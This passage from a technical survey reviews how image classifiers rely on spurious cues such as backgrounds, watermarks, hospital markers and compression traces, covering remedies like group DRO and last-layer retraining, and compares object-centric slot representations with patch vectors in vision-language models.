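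A ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories correctly classified 96.3% of the original photographs, 89.9% of the images with objects pasted onto matching backgrounds, and 75.6% of those with random backgrounds. Pasting therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and switching from matching to random backgrounds lowered it by another 14. For a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, that switch lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer categories or more training images explained the difference between the two models, but neither accounted for much of it.

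Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, and the networks classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the original photographs, a standard network gave the right answer for the whole image but not for the same object on a random background. They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network name the background's category, though most backgrounds were much less harmful.

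More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. They seem to extract more information from every part of the image while giving the object more weight.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds that Kirichenko and colleagues later used. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, which fall into four groups:

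| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average was high because few images had a conflicting background. Worst-group accuracy has since become the standard measure for such datasets. Later studies report worst-group accuracy of 73% to 75% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so small differences between papers mean little.

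### Watermarks and hospital markings

Some accidental cues are small marks that nobody intended as part of the picture. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a horse classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection. By mapping which pixels contributed to its decisions, they found that it was responding to a photographer's copyright tag. The classifier no longer recognized a horse when the tag was erased, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when the tag was added. According to *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), 15% to 20% of the horse images in the collection had watermarks.

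That study also recreated the problem with ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse training images. Even though the other 90% had no watermark, the classifier labeled some images as horses only because of the watermark, and altering that region alone changed the label to "zebra".

In medical images, a mark of this kind can identify the hospital. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two hospital systems used for training than in the other, so recognizing the hospital helped predict the label. The AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.93 on new images from those two systems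 and 0.82 on images from a third. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar failure in networks for detecting Covid-19, which did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

New hospitals also differ in patients and equipment, so a drop in performance does not show which cue a model relied on. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) addressed this problem by adding a known cue to the images. The researchers assigned a symbol to each of five X-ray findings and stamped the symbols on most training images, usually matching the labels. They made two versions of the test set, one with the symbol on every image that showed the finding and one with it on every image that did not. A model that relies on the symbol does very well on the first version and very badly on the second, while a model that relies on the lungs does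 about equally well on both.

### Traces of the camera and the image file

People usually cannot see how strongly an image file has been compressed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 pretrained encoders represent properties like this. They saved ImageNet photographs at six levels of JPEG compression, which shrinks files by discarding fine detail, and trained a linear probe to identify the level from each encoder's vectors. With some encoders trained on captions, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

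The vectors also contain information about which camera took the photograph. The researchers covered 95% of each photograph so that a probe couldn't infer the camera from the subject. The probe still picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% by chance.

These traces can change what a system retrieves. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find its match from the other type of camera among many distractors. One encoder succeeded almost every time when the distractors came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query. It treated pictures as similar partly because similar cameras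 had taken them. Encoders trained by self-distillation, such as DINOv2, were less sensitive to camera type than those trained on captions.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced the effect to the training data. In a large collection of web images, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this explanation, they gave each ImageNet category its own compression setting and varied the share of its images that used that setting. A ResNet-50 relied more on compression as this share grew. Its accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same artificial link between category and compression. It also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which they had not manipulated, so it had apparently learned to use fine pixel traces in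 general.

### Training on the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. Suppose that at some point in training on Waterbirds the loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.2 for waterbirds on water, 0.8 for landbirds on water and 1.6 for waterbirds on land. Because the two conflicting groups are so small, the average is only 0.17. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

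min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group *g*. In the example, this objective equals 1.6, so training can reduce it only by improving on waterbirds on land.

Switching abruptly to whichever group is worst makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeat these steps:

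1. Draw an image from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · loss), where η_q sets the speed of change, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

If all four groups start with a weight of 0.25 and η_q is 0.5, one update for each group with the losses above raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.38 and lowers that of landbirds on land to 0.18. Waterbirds on land, the smallest group with about 1% of the images, now have the most influence.

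The worst-group objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can memorize all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Setting | Ordinary objective | Worst-group objective |
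|---|---|---|
| Full training, usual penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Full training, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorization made ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit every image fails on the rare ones. The same restriction improved training with the worst-group objective.

Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 88.0% for sampling all groups equally often. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

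### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that changing only the final layer could work as well:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Assemble a smaller set with equal numbers of images from every combination of label and accidental cue.
3. Pass these images through the encoder, without changing it, and store the vectors.
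4. Discard the final layer and train a new one on the stored vectors, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They retrained the last layer on ten balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. They also tested a classifier that recognizes blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 1% of the training images, and the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

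*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also reports higher worst-group accuracy for the simpler method, last-layer retraining, than for group DRO. With a ResNet-50, last-layer retraining reached 92.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.6% for group DRO. On two collections of objects in varied settings, it reached 72.8% compared with 67.1% (MetaShift) and 87.3% compared with 76.1% (NICO++).

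This result agrees with the earlier test on plain gray backgrounds, in which the encoder represented information that the network's answers did not reflect. A final layer cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded, so when new weights in that layer raise worst-group accuracy by 18 points, the encoder's vectors must already have contained the information needed to tell the birds apart, in a form that a weighted sum can use.

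This conclusion has limits. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network may discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

Other evidence on how a cue spreads through the layers comes from Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*. They run a network on an image and on a copy without the accidental cue. At one layer, they then replace the vectors at the cue's location with those from the copy and let the network finish. If z is the score for the original answer, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

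W = (z_original − z_replaced) / (z_original − z_copy).

W is high in early layers. In later layers, the cue's information spreads beyond its original location, until replacing the vectors at that location has little effect. Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late stage may change the final answer without removing the dependence that has built up. But their test replaces vectors only at the cue's original location. A new final layer can reduce the weight of background features wherever they are, so the two results are compatible.

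### Recent encoders on the same tests

Large pretrained encoders have nearly closed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In *$A^2$* (2026), the largest DINOv2 model reached 98.0% average and 94.9% worst-group accuracy without group labels. However, it classified a center crop of each image, and *$A^2$* warns that birds in this dataset tend to be near the center. Cropping there removes part of the misleading background. The smallest DINOv2 model had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% with center crops and 32.4% with random crops.

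Caption-trained encoders also do well with a suitable classifier. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% worst-group accuracy for a CLIP encoder with a method that reweights its features. The paper's own method did better, and was almost as accurate when the background matched the bird in every training image. On a vehicle task with varied settings, results with SigLIP 2 were consistent with those for CLIP.

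Harder tests still show a large dependence on background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that simply fine-tuning DINOv2 beat all the earlier robustness methods it compared on MetaShift and Waterbirds. But when the task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, a DINOv2 model's accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary photographs to 68.4% on new backgrounds. The accuracy of a system that used extra training labels and masked out the background before the encoder fell only from 91.4% to 88.8%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the background rather than from pasting the bird onto it. Telling a duck from a sparrow requires much less detail than naming a species, so a good score on the two-category test does not carry over to species identification.

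The same paper also covers detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. A DINOv2 model had an AUC of 90.6% overall but 40.6% in the worst group, below the 50% expected by chance. In that group, it tended to give healthy patients higher scores for a collapsed lung than patients who had one. Treatment tubes are a well-known false cue for this condition, since many patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube when the X-ray is taken. Pretraining on ordinary photographs evidently does not prevent a classifier from learning a strong medical shortcut.

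### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Real images can contain several shortcuts, unlike Waterbirds, which was built with one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and another object in the scene predict the label. They found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet.

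Extending the earlier cow and camel example shows how this can happen. Suppose every cow in the training images appears with grass and a fence, and every camel with sand and a tent. Grass and a fence each have a feature value of +3, sand and a tent each have −3, and the animal's form has +1 for a cow or −1 for a camel. The smallest weights that score every training cow at least 1 and every training camel at most −1 are about 0.16 for the background, 0.16 for the extra object and 0.05 for the form. A cow on grass beside a tent still gets a slightly positive score, because the grass and tent cancel out, leaving only the contribution from the cow's form.

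Now suppose somebody repairs the training set by randomizing the backgrounds. The background's weight falls to zero, but the extra object's weight rises to 0.3 and the form's to 0.1. The same cow beside a tent now scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the classifier labels it "camel", an error the original classifier did not make.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes an ensemble of last layers to deal with several shortcuts together. Stojnić and colleagues, by contrast, found that fixing one shortcut can also weaken others. They added a linear layer to pretrained encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings while keeping the vectors close to the originals. This also made the encoders less sensitive to other processing and to the camera used. The two findings probably differ because compression, resizing and camera traces all lie in fine pixel detail, so one change can weaken them together, whereas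 a background and a fence are separate pieces of evidence.

### Repairs for shortcuts nobody has identified

Group DRO requires a label for the accidental cue on every training image. Last-layer retraining needs these labels only for the balanced set, but researchers still have to know which cue to balance, and they would not balance one they had never considered, such as JPEG compression. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also notes that the retraining images must be free of the false correlation.

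Some methods, such as Just Train Twice, try to guess which images belong to the rare groups. Just Train Twice trains one network to find likely examples from those groups, then trains another with more emphasis on them. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, well above that of ordinary training. But it needs group labels on a separate set of images to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues say that virtually all such methods do.

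General changes to the training images need no such labels. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly altering colors, blurring images and removing color during ordinary ImageNet training greatly reduced a ResNet-50's sensitivity to camera and processing traces. Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. These changes work because they disturb fine pixel detail, so they would not remove background cues such as a beach or a fence.

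Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that unknown shortcuts are an especially serious problem for rare categories. If a training set has only a few photographs of speedboats, all of them may show open sea. Their method uses heat maps of the image regions that support each answer. For an image from a rare category, it combines the heat maps of the common categories that the network ranks as most likely, giving more weight to compact and connected ones, and trains the network to base its answer on similar regions. This improved accuracy on several unbalanced datasets without labels for shortcuts. However, the method assumes that a compact region is likely to be the object, which is reasonable when the shortcut is the sea but may fail when the shortcut is itself compact, such as a copyright tag.

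### When context is good evidence

A natural reply is that a good recognizer should use context. Xiao and colleagues note that people do so, and that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. Probability theory supports this. If cows and camels are equally common, and the background is otherwise unrelated to how clearly the animal's form appears, the odds of a cow are

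[P(form | cow) / P(form | camel)] × [P / P].

Suppose 95% of cows and 5% of camels stand on grass. Grass then multiplies the odds of a cow by 19. If a blurred outline favors a camel by 3 to 1, the combined odds still favor a cow by about 6 to 1. If a clear view favors a camel by 100 to 1, the combined odds favor a camel by about 5 to 1. A classifier that weighed the evidence this way would make fewer errors than one that ignored the grass.

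Using context becomes an error when the system keeps relying on a correlation that no longer holds. On a ranch where both animals graze on grass, the second factor is 1, and the blurred animal is probably a camel. A system also makes errors when it gives context more weight than the training data justify, so that context overrides a clear view of the object.

On images with the training mix, group DRO's average accuracy is 3.5 points lower than ordinary training's, so it makes about twice as many errors. But its accuracy should stay at about 91% or higher for any mixture of the four groups, while an ordinary classifier's could fall to 64%. Group DRO is worth using if the mix is likely to change or if errors on rare combinations are especially harmful.

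In medicine, a cue can be statistically valid and still be useless. A patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases is more likely to have pneumonia, but the doctor already knows which hospital it is and wants to know what the X-ray adds. Camera and compression traces, by contrast, are useful for detecting AI-generated images, and Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to them were better at this task.

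### Testing whether the dependence is gone

To show that a model no longer depends on a cue, researchers would change only that cue. They could place the same cow on a different pasture, on a beach and on a plain background, then compare the scores as well as the labels. The different pasture would measure the effect of pasting itself, as in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) adds controls by showing cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds. It found that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, so a test with only mildly unusual scenes could miss much of the problem. The results should include the worst combination of object and cue, since an average can hide it.

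The test should also vary cues that the repair did not target. For a model trained on random backgrounds, researchers would vary watermarks, nearby objects and compression, separately and together, to see whether the model had come to rely more on any of them. They would then repeat these tests after fine-tuning the model for a new task. Park and colleagues found that a single pass of training on images whose texture reliably predicted the label could undo most of the benefit of earlier training, and an accidental background cue might have the same effect.

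These tests cover only cues that researchers have thought of. Testing at new camera locations and hospitals is a broader check because it changes many cues at once, including unknown ones. Researchers would need to match the images by species or disease and by how clearly the animal or signs of disease appear, because images from a new site can also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to accidental cues. If accuracy stayed the same across many such sites, any remaining dependence on accidental cues would have to be small or limited to cues that all the sites shared.

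## Whether explicit object representations beat ordinary image features

A classifier that ignores the background may still fail to record which property belongs to which object. The beach photograph contains something red, something brown, a hat and a cow, but so would a photograph of a red cow and a child in a brown hat. Two studies from 2026 tested whether slots keep such combinations apart better than an encoder's ordinary patch vectors, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, by Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, found that slots work better for new combinations of familiar properties, at least when data or computing power is limited. Dev and colleagues found that patch vectors lead to better answers about photographs in almost every test.

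### The binding problem

The binding problem is the problem of working out which properties belong together. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people solve it by attending to one location at a time and joining the features they find there. Without that step, people can see illusory conjunctions, such as a blue circle and a red square instead of a red circle and a blue square. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language models and includes role errors, such as "the pants are wearing the man".

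Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define how much of this information a representation contains. Let *F* list which features are present in a scene and *O* list which objects are present, where an object is a combination of features. The binding information in a representation *Z* is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone reads *Z* and H(O | Z) is what remains afterward. Subtracting I(F; Z), the information about features alone, leaves the part that features cannot explain.

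Suppose a scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. *F* is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them, and H(O) is 1 bit. If a probe that reads *Z* always identifies the scene, *Z* contains the full bit. If the probe is right 90% of the time and its confidence matches its accuracy, it recovers about 0.53 bits.

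Huang and colleagues found that the class token of a vision transformer contains less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects, but the full set of patch vectors contains almost all of it. Slots may therefore help by making this information easier to use, rather than by supplying information the patch vectors lack.

That could matter because representations that help with new combinations also make binding harder. If an encoder represents a red cube as a "red" vector plus a "cube" vector, a model trained on red spheres and blue cubes has both vectors it needs to recognize a red cube. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that encoders need this additive structure to generalize. But a red square beside a blue circle gives the same sum as a blue square beside a red circle, so the model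 needs another way to keep the objects separate.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The similarities among the model's object vectors correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if color and shape have separate codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination has its own code. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

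### New combinations in synthetic worlds

Kapl and colleagues used computer-drawn scenes of three to six objects in three styles. CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with detailed surface materials, has objects in eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which makes 192 combinations. Super-CLEVR shows vehicles, and MOVi-C shows household objects such as shoes and toasters. The researchers reserved 20% of the combinations for testing. For CLEVRTex, the easy training set used the other 80% (about 154 combinations), the medium set 40%, and the hard set only 20% (about 38). Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image.

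The ordinary representation was DINOv2's 256 patch vectors. The slot system, DINOSAURv2, is a version of DINOSAUR that compresses those vectors into seven slots. A small transformer with two or five layers took the question and the image vectors and chose an answer from a fixed list. Kapl and colleagues trained it from scratch for each kind of input. The table shows accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex.

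| Answering model | Training set | DINOv2 patch vectors | Change with slots (points) | True object properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 94.6% |
| 2 layers | Medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 89.0% |
| 2 layers | Hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 70.2% |
| 5 layers | Easy | 85.4% | −2.9 | 99.2% |
| 5 layers | Medium | 70.3% | +3.0 | 97.5% |
| 5 layers | Hard | 55.4% | +0.1 | 76.2% |

A model that received only the question scored about 42%. With two layers, slots were clearly better on all three sets, but adding three more layers removed most of their advantage, apparently because the larger model could do much of the grouping itself. The last column shows models that received a correct list of every object's properties. Even these did badly after training on the hard set, so part of the failure there comes from the answering model and would remain with perfect vision.

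CLEVRTex was also the most favorable of the three worlds for slots. In the other two, the change with slots ranged from −0.3 to +1.6 points with the smaller answering model and from −3.5 to +0.4 with the larger one.

To test whether slots did well simply because seven vectors are easier to handle than 256, Kapl and colleagues added a layer that learned to reduce DINOv2's output to seven vectors without slot attention. On CLEVRTex, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, so a short input alone was not enough. Seven vectors from ordinary clustering did much worse still. However, the slot system had another advantage, since it had already trained on images from each synthetic world before question answering began. DINOv2 had not, and the added layer learned about these worlds only through the answers.

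However, the results with seven slots may understate what the method can do. With 11 slots and the larger answering model, accuracy on the three CLEVRTex sets was 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, slightly above DINOv2 on each.

### Photographs and pretrained language models

Dev and colleagues connected four slot systems, and the encoders beneath them, to pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They trained each combination on 558,000 images with text and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions. The table gives scores with Phi-4, which has 3.8 billion weights. For each test, it lists the best slot system built on DINOv2.

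| Test | What it asks | DINOv2 patch vectors | Best slot system |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 86.8 | 82.5 |
| CV-Bench | Counts, spatial relations, depth | 62.9 | 57.8 |
| GQA | Properties and relations | 61.9 | 54.3 |
| RefCOCO | Where a described object is | 65.5 | 43.9 |

The loss is by far the largest on RefCOCO, where the system has to find what a phrase like "the man on the left" refers to. Even the patch vectors of the original DINO, an older and weaker encoder, scored 46.2 there. Slots also did badly at counting, although having one vector per object should help with that. On the counting part of CV-Bench, the best slot system scored 46.4 and DINOv2 scored 56.1.

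DINOv2 kept its lead with larger language models. On GQA, it beat the best slot system by 4.5 points with the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 7.4 with the largest. Slot systems scored higher in a few cases, mostly on questions about depth and distance. With a 3-billion-parameter model, for example, one slot system scored 58.8 on distance questions, compared with 55.3 for DINOv2.

### Why the studies disagree

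The two experiments differ in almost everything except the encoder.

| | Kapl and colleagues | Dev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Computer-drawn scenes | Mostly photographs |
| Training images for slots | The same synthetic world as the test | General photograph collections such as COCO |
| Answering model | Two or five layers, trained from scratch | Pretrained language model |
| Answers | Chosen from 28 to 106 options | Free text |
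| New in the test | Combinations of properties | Images and questions |

The last row matters most for the dispute. Dev and colleagues did not reserve any combinations of properties for testing, so their results do not contradict the claim that slots help with new combinations. Kapl and colleagues do not show that slots would help a large language model answer everyday questions about photographs.

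Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the synthetic test, ran experiments that fall between the two. They used photographs and a pretrained language model, but they trained their slots on the images of each task, and an adapter converted every input, slots or patches, into 64 vectors. On GQA, DINOv2's patch vectors reached 49.3%, the best version with a hierarchy of slots 48.6%, and seven ordinary slots 47.5%. Since the patch vectors led by less than 2 points, photographs alone probably do not explain the much larger gap that Dev and colleagues found.

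Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good result. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, used nearly the same training method as Dev and colleagues but added a control that replaced the image vectors with random noise. With Phi-2 as the language model, GQA accuracy was 38.2% with noise, 53.9% with the best slot system and 57.8% with DINOv2. Seven slots therefore gave about 80% of the improvement over noise that 196 patch vectors gave. Singh and colleagues call that competitive, while Dev and colleagues treat similar gaps as evidence against slots.

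Singh and colleagues also used SugarCrepe, a test closer to the binding problem. A system has to choose between a true caption and a false one that may, for instance, swap the properties of two objects. DINOv2 scored 82.1% and the best slot system scored 77.3%. DINOv2 was also ahead with a larger language model. If current slots made binding easier in photographs, slot systems should have an advantage on this test. But SugarCrepe also includes false captions with added or replaced objects, so it does not measure binding alone.

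### Three causes of the loss

Dev and colleagues trace the poor results to three weaknesses in the slots.

One is that slots separate objects less well than patch vectors do. The researchers chose pairs of patches from photographs with at least five objects and asked whether both patches lay on the same object. For DINOv2, they used the same-object probe. For the slot systems, they checked whether both patches belonged to the same slot.

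| | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with probe | 71.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| FT-DINO | 75.4% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| GLASS | 69.0% | 67.2% | 62.1% |

A slot system divides an image in only one way, whereas similarities between patch vectors can support several divisions, picking out a whole cow or just its head. But the comparison gave DINOv2 an advantage, because the probe was trained on outlines drawn by people and the slots were not. FT-DINO, a slot system that also adjusts the encoder, did better on large objects. That result fits Singal's finding that the same-object signal in patch vectors fades with distance.

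The next weakness is a loss of information when the system turns patches into slots. Dev and colleagues kept each slot's mask, the region it covers, but replaced the slot itself with the plain average of DINOv2's vectors in that region:

z_j = (1/|M_j|) Σ_(i in M_j) f_i,

where M_j is the set of patches in mask *j* and f_i is the vector for patch *i*. The division of the image stays the same, so any improvement must come from the contents of the vectors. The table compares the two versions on CV-Bench, with the language model Vicuna, and on naming an object's category with a linear probe.

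| System and number of slots | CV-Bench: slot | CV-Bench: average | Category: slot | Category: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| FT-DINO, 7 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 49.1% | 61.2% |
| FT-DINO, 64 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 66.4% | 74.6% |
| FT-DINO, 144 | 56.9 | 58.7 | 68.9% | 77.7% |

Only some slot systems lose much information in encoding. FT-DINO's slots clearly lose information that simple averaging preserves, even with more slots, while DINOSAURv2's lose almost nothing by the same measure. The difference may be partly due to size, since each FT-DINO slot has 256 numbers and each DINOSAURv2 slot has 768.

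Seven averages from FT-DINO's masks came within a point of the full set of patch vectors, which scored 59.2 on CV-Bench with the same language model. On POPE, the averages scored 83.0 and the full set scored 86.8. A short list of objects is evidently enough for some questions, but a question about a small item such as a remote control may depend on details that averaging removes.

The third weakness is that slots record individual properties poorly. Dev and colleagues list category, color and position as properties, but test only category and position. A linear probe on seven slots explained roughly half the variation in object position, compared with about 70% for a probe on averages over 144 regions. Smaller regions give a more exact location, so these figures do not isolate the effect of slots.

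Poor position information could be especially harmful inside a language model. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models first locate an object and then use that location to retrieve its properties. Dev and colleagues looked for this location signal using 197 questions about spatial relations. The correlation between the language model's internal state and the object's position peaked at about 0.25 with DINOv2's patch vectors and stayed below 0.13 with slots. Both correlations are weak, but the difference is consistent with the large loss on RefCOCO.

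### Errors that arise in the language model

Patch vectors do not completely solve the problem either. When Dev and colleagues blacked out everything in the image that the question did not mention, two vision-language models that use patch vectors became more accurate. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 80.5% to 81.7% and Qwen-2.5-VL from 78.7% to 81.9%. On CV-Bench, both gained about 1 point.

To find out whether the irrelevant objects had disturbed the encoder or the language model, the researchers encoded the original and blacked-out images separately and mixed the resulting vectors. On POPE, Qwen scored 81.5% with the original vectors for the relevant objects and blacked-out vectors for the rest, and 79.1% with the reverse mixture. Removing the irrelevant vectors from the language model's input thus accounted for 2.8 of the 3.2 points gained, even though the encoder had processed the relevant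 objects in a cluttered scene. For LLaVA on CV-Bench, the two mixtures differed by only 0.2 points.

Some of the gain on POPE may instead come from the object detector used to choose what to black out. If a question asks about a remote and the detector finds none, the picture may go entirely black, which is a strong hint that the answer is no. CV-Bench offers fewer hints of this kind, and its gains were smaller.

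Haputhanthri and colleagues addressed interference in the language model without using slots, by training models to write down each object's coordinates in turn before answering. This resembles Treisman's theory, in which people attend to one location at a time. The training eliminated binding errors in their tests and helped the models generalize to new conditions. In Molmo, a model already trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the model tended to give the second object's coordinates. Keeping objects apart therefore seems important, but a system can do it by processing them one at a time as well as by using a fixed set of vectors.

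### Which claims for slots survive

There is good evidence from synthetic worlds that slots save data and computation. On MOVi-C's easy set, patch vectors matched slots only when the larger answering model trained on all 40,000 images. On Super-CLEVR's easy set, the model using patch vectors needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best result with slots, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. But variety in the training data mattered more than the choice of representation. Nearly all the systems did as well with about 16,000 images from the easy set as with 40,000 from the medium set, which had half as many combinations.

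The evidence also still supports the claim that dividing an image well into objects improves answers. Singh and colleagues found that systems with better masks did not give better answers, but those systems also differed in what their slots contained. Dev and colleagues removed that difference by using averaged DINOv2 vectors for every system. FT-DINO's more accurate masks then scored 58.5 on CV-Bench, compared with 56.2 for DINOSAURv2's.

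A narrow set of slots might also block shortcuts, as *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) argues for robots that learn by imitation. Because slots compete for patches, none can take in the whole image and use statistics of the entire scene. In the paper's example, though, one slot covered 122 of 196 patches, mostly the table. A slot like that could still pass on an accidental background cue.

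Patch vectors contain nearly all the information about which properties belong to which object, and pretrained language models generally answer questions better with them than with current slots. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that a network needs slots to bind properties to objects. Neither study tested whether slots help such models with new combinations of properties in photographs.

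### Separating a flaw in slots from a flaw in the idea

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* proposes an alternative to slot attention: cutting objects out of the image with a segmentation model and encoding each one separately. If explicit objects are useful but slots are a poor way to represent them, a system that outlines objects accurately and preserves their features should do better than both slots and ordinary patches.

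An experiment could test this by giving the same language model five versions of each image:

1. All the patch vectors.
2. Learned slots.
3. One averaged patch vector for each object, using outlines drawn by people.
4. The same number of averages over regular blocks that ignore the objects.
5. All the patch vectors, each with a tag identifying its object in the human outlines.

The researchers would train a separate copy of the language model on each version, then test it on familiar and new combinations of properties. The regular blocks would show how much compression alone hurts performance. If the averages over true objects did better than both the blocks and the learned slots, dividing the image into objects would be useful, but current slots would be dividing it badly. If those averages did worse than the full patch vectors but the tagged vectors did better, the problem would be compressing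 the objects, not marking them. If even the tags did not help with new combinations, explicit objects would add little to what the language model can already extract from the patch vectors.

Sorting the wrong answers by type would also help. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes answers that describe a neighboring object of the same kind from answers that match nothing in the image. If a system calls one child's hat blue because the next child's hat is blue, it has detected the color but assigned it to the wrong child. Object tags should reduce this kind of error in particular.

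It is hard to guarantee that a photograph shows a new combination of object and surface, because DINOv2 and the language model have already been trained on enormous collections. The researchers could paint or cover everyday objects in unusual ways, photograph them, and keep some pairings of object and surface out of all further training. They would also need to repeat the test with small and large language models, because three extra layers removed most of the advantage of slots in the synthetic worlds.

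## Whether vision-language models read the scene or guess it

A vision-language model can answer some questions about the beach photograph without using the photograph. If someone asks what color the cow is, "brown" is a good guess, because the language model inside the system learned from text that many cows are brown. A model's language prior is what it can guess from the question and general knowledge, without the image. An answer from the prior is a shortcut, much like labeling an animal "cow" because the background is a pasture. It is usually right for ordinary scenes but often wrong for unusual ones.

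### Two routes to the same answer

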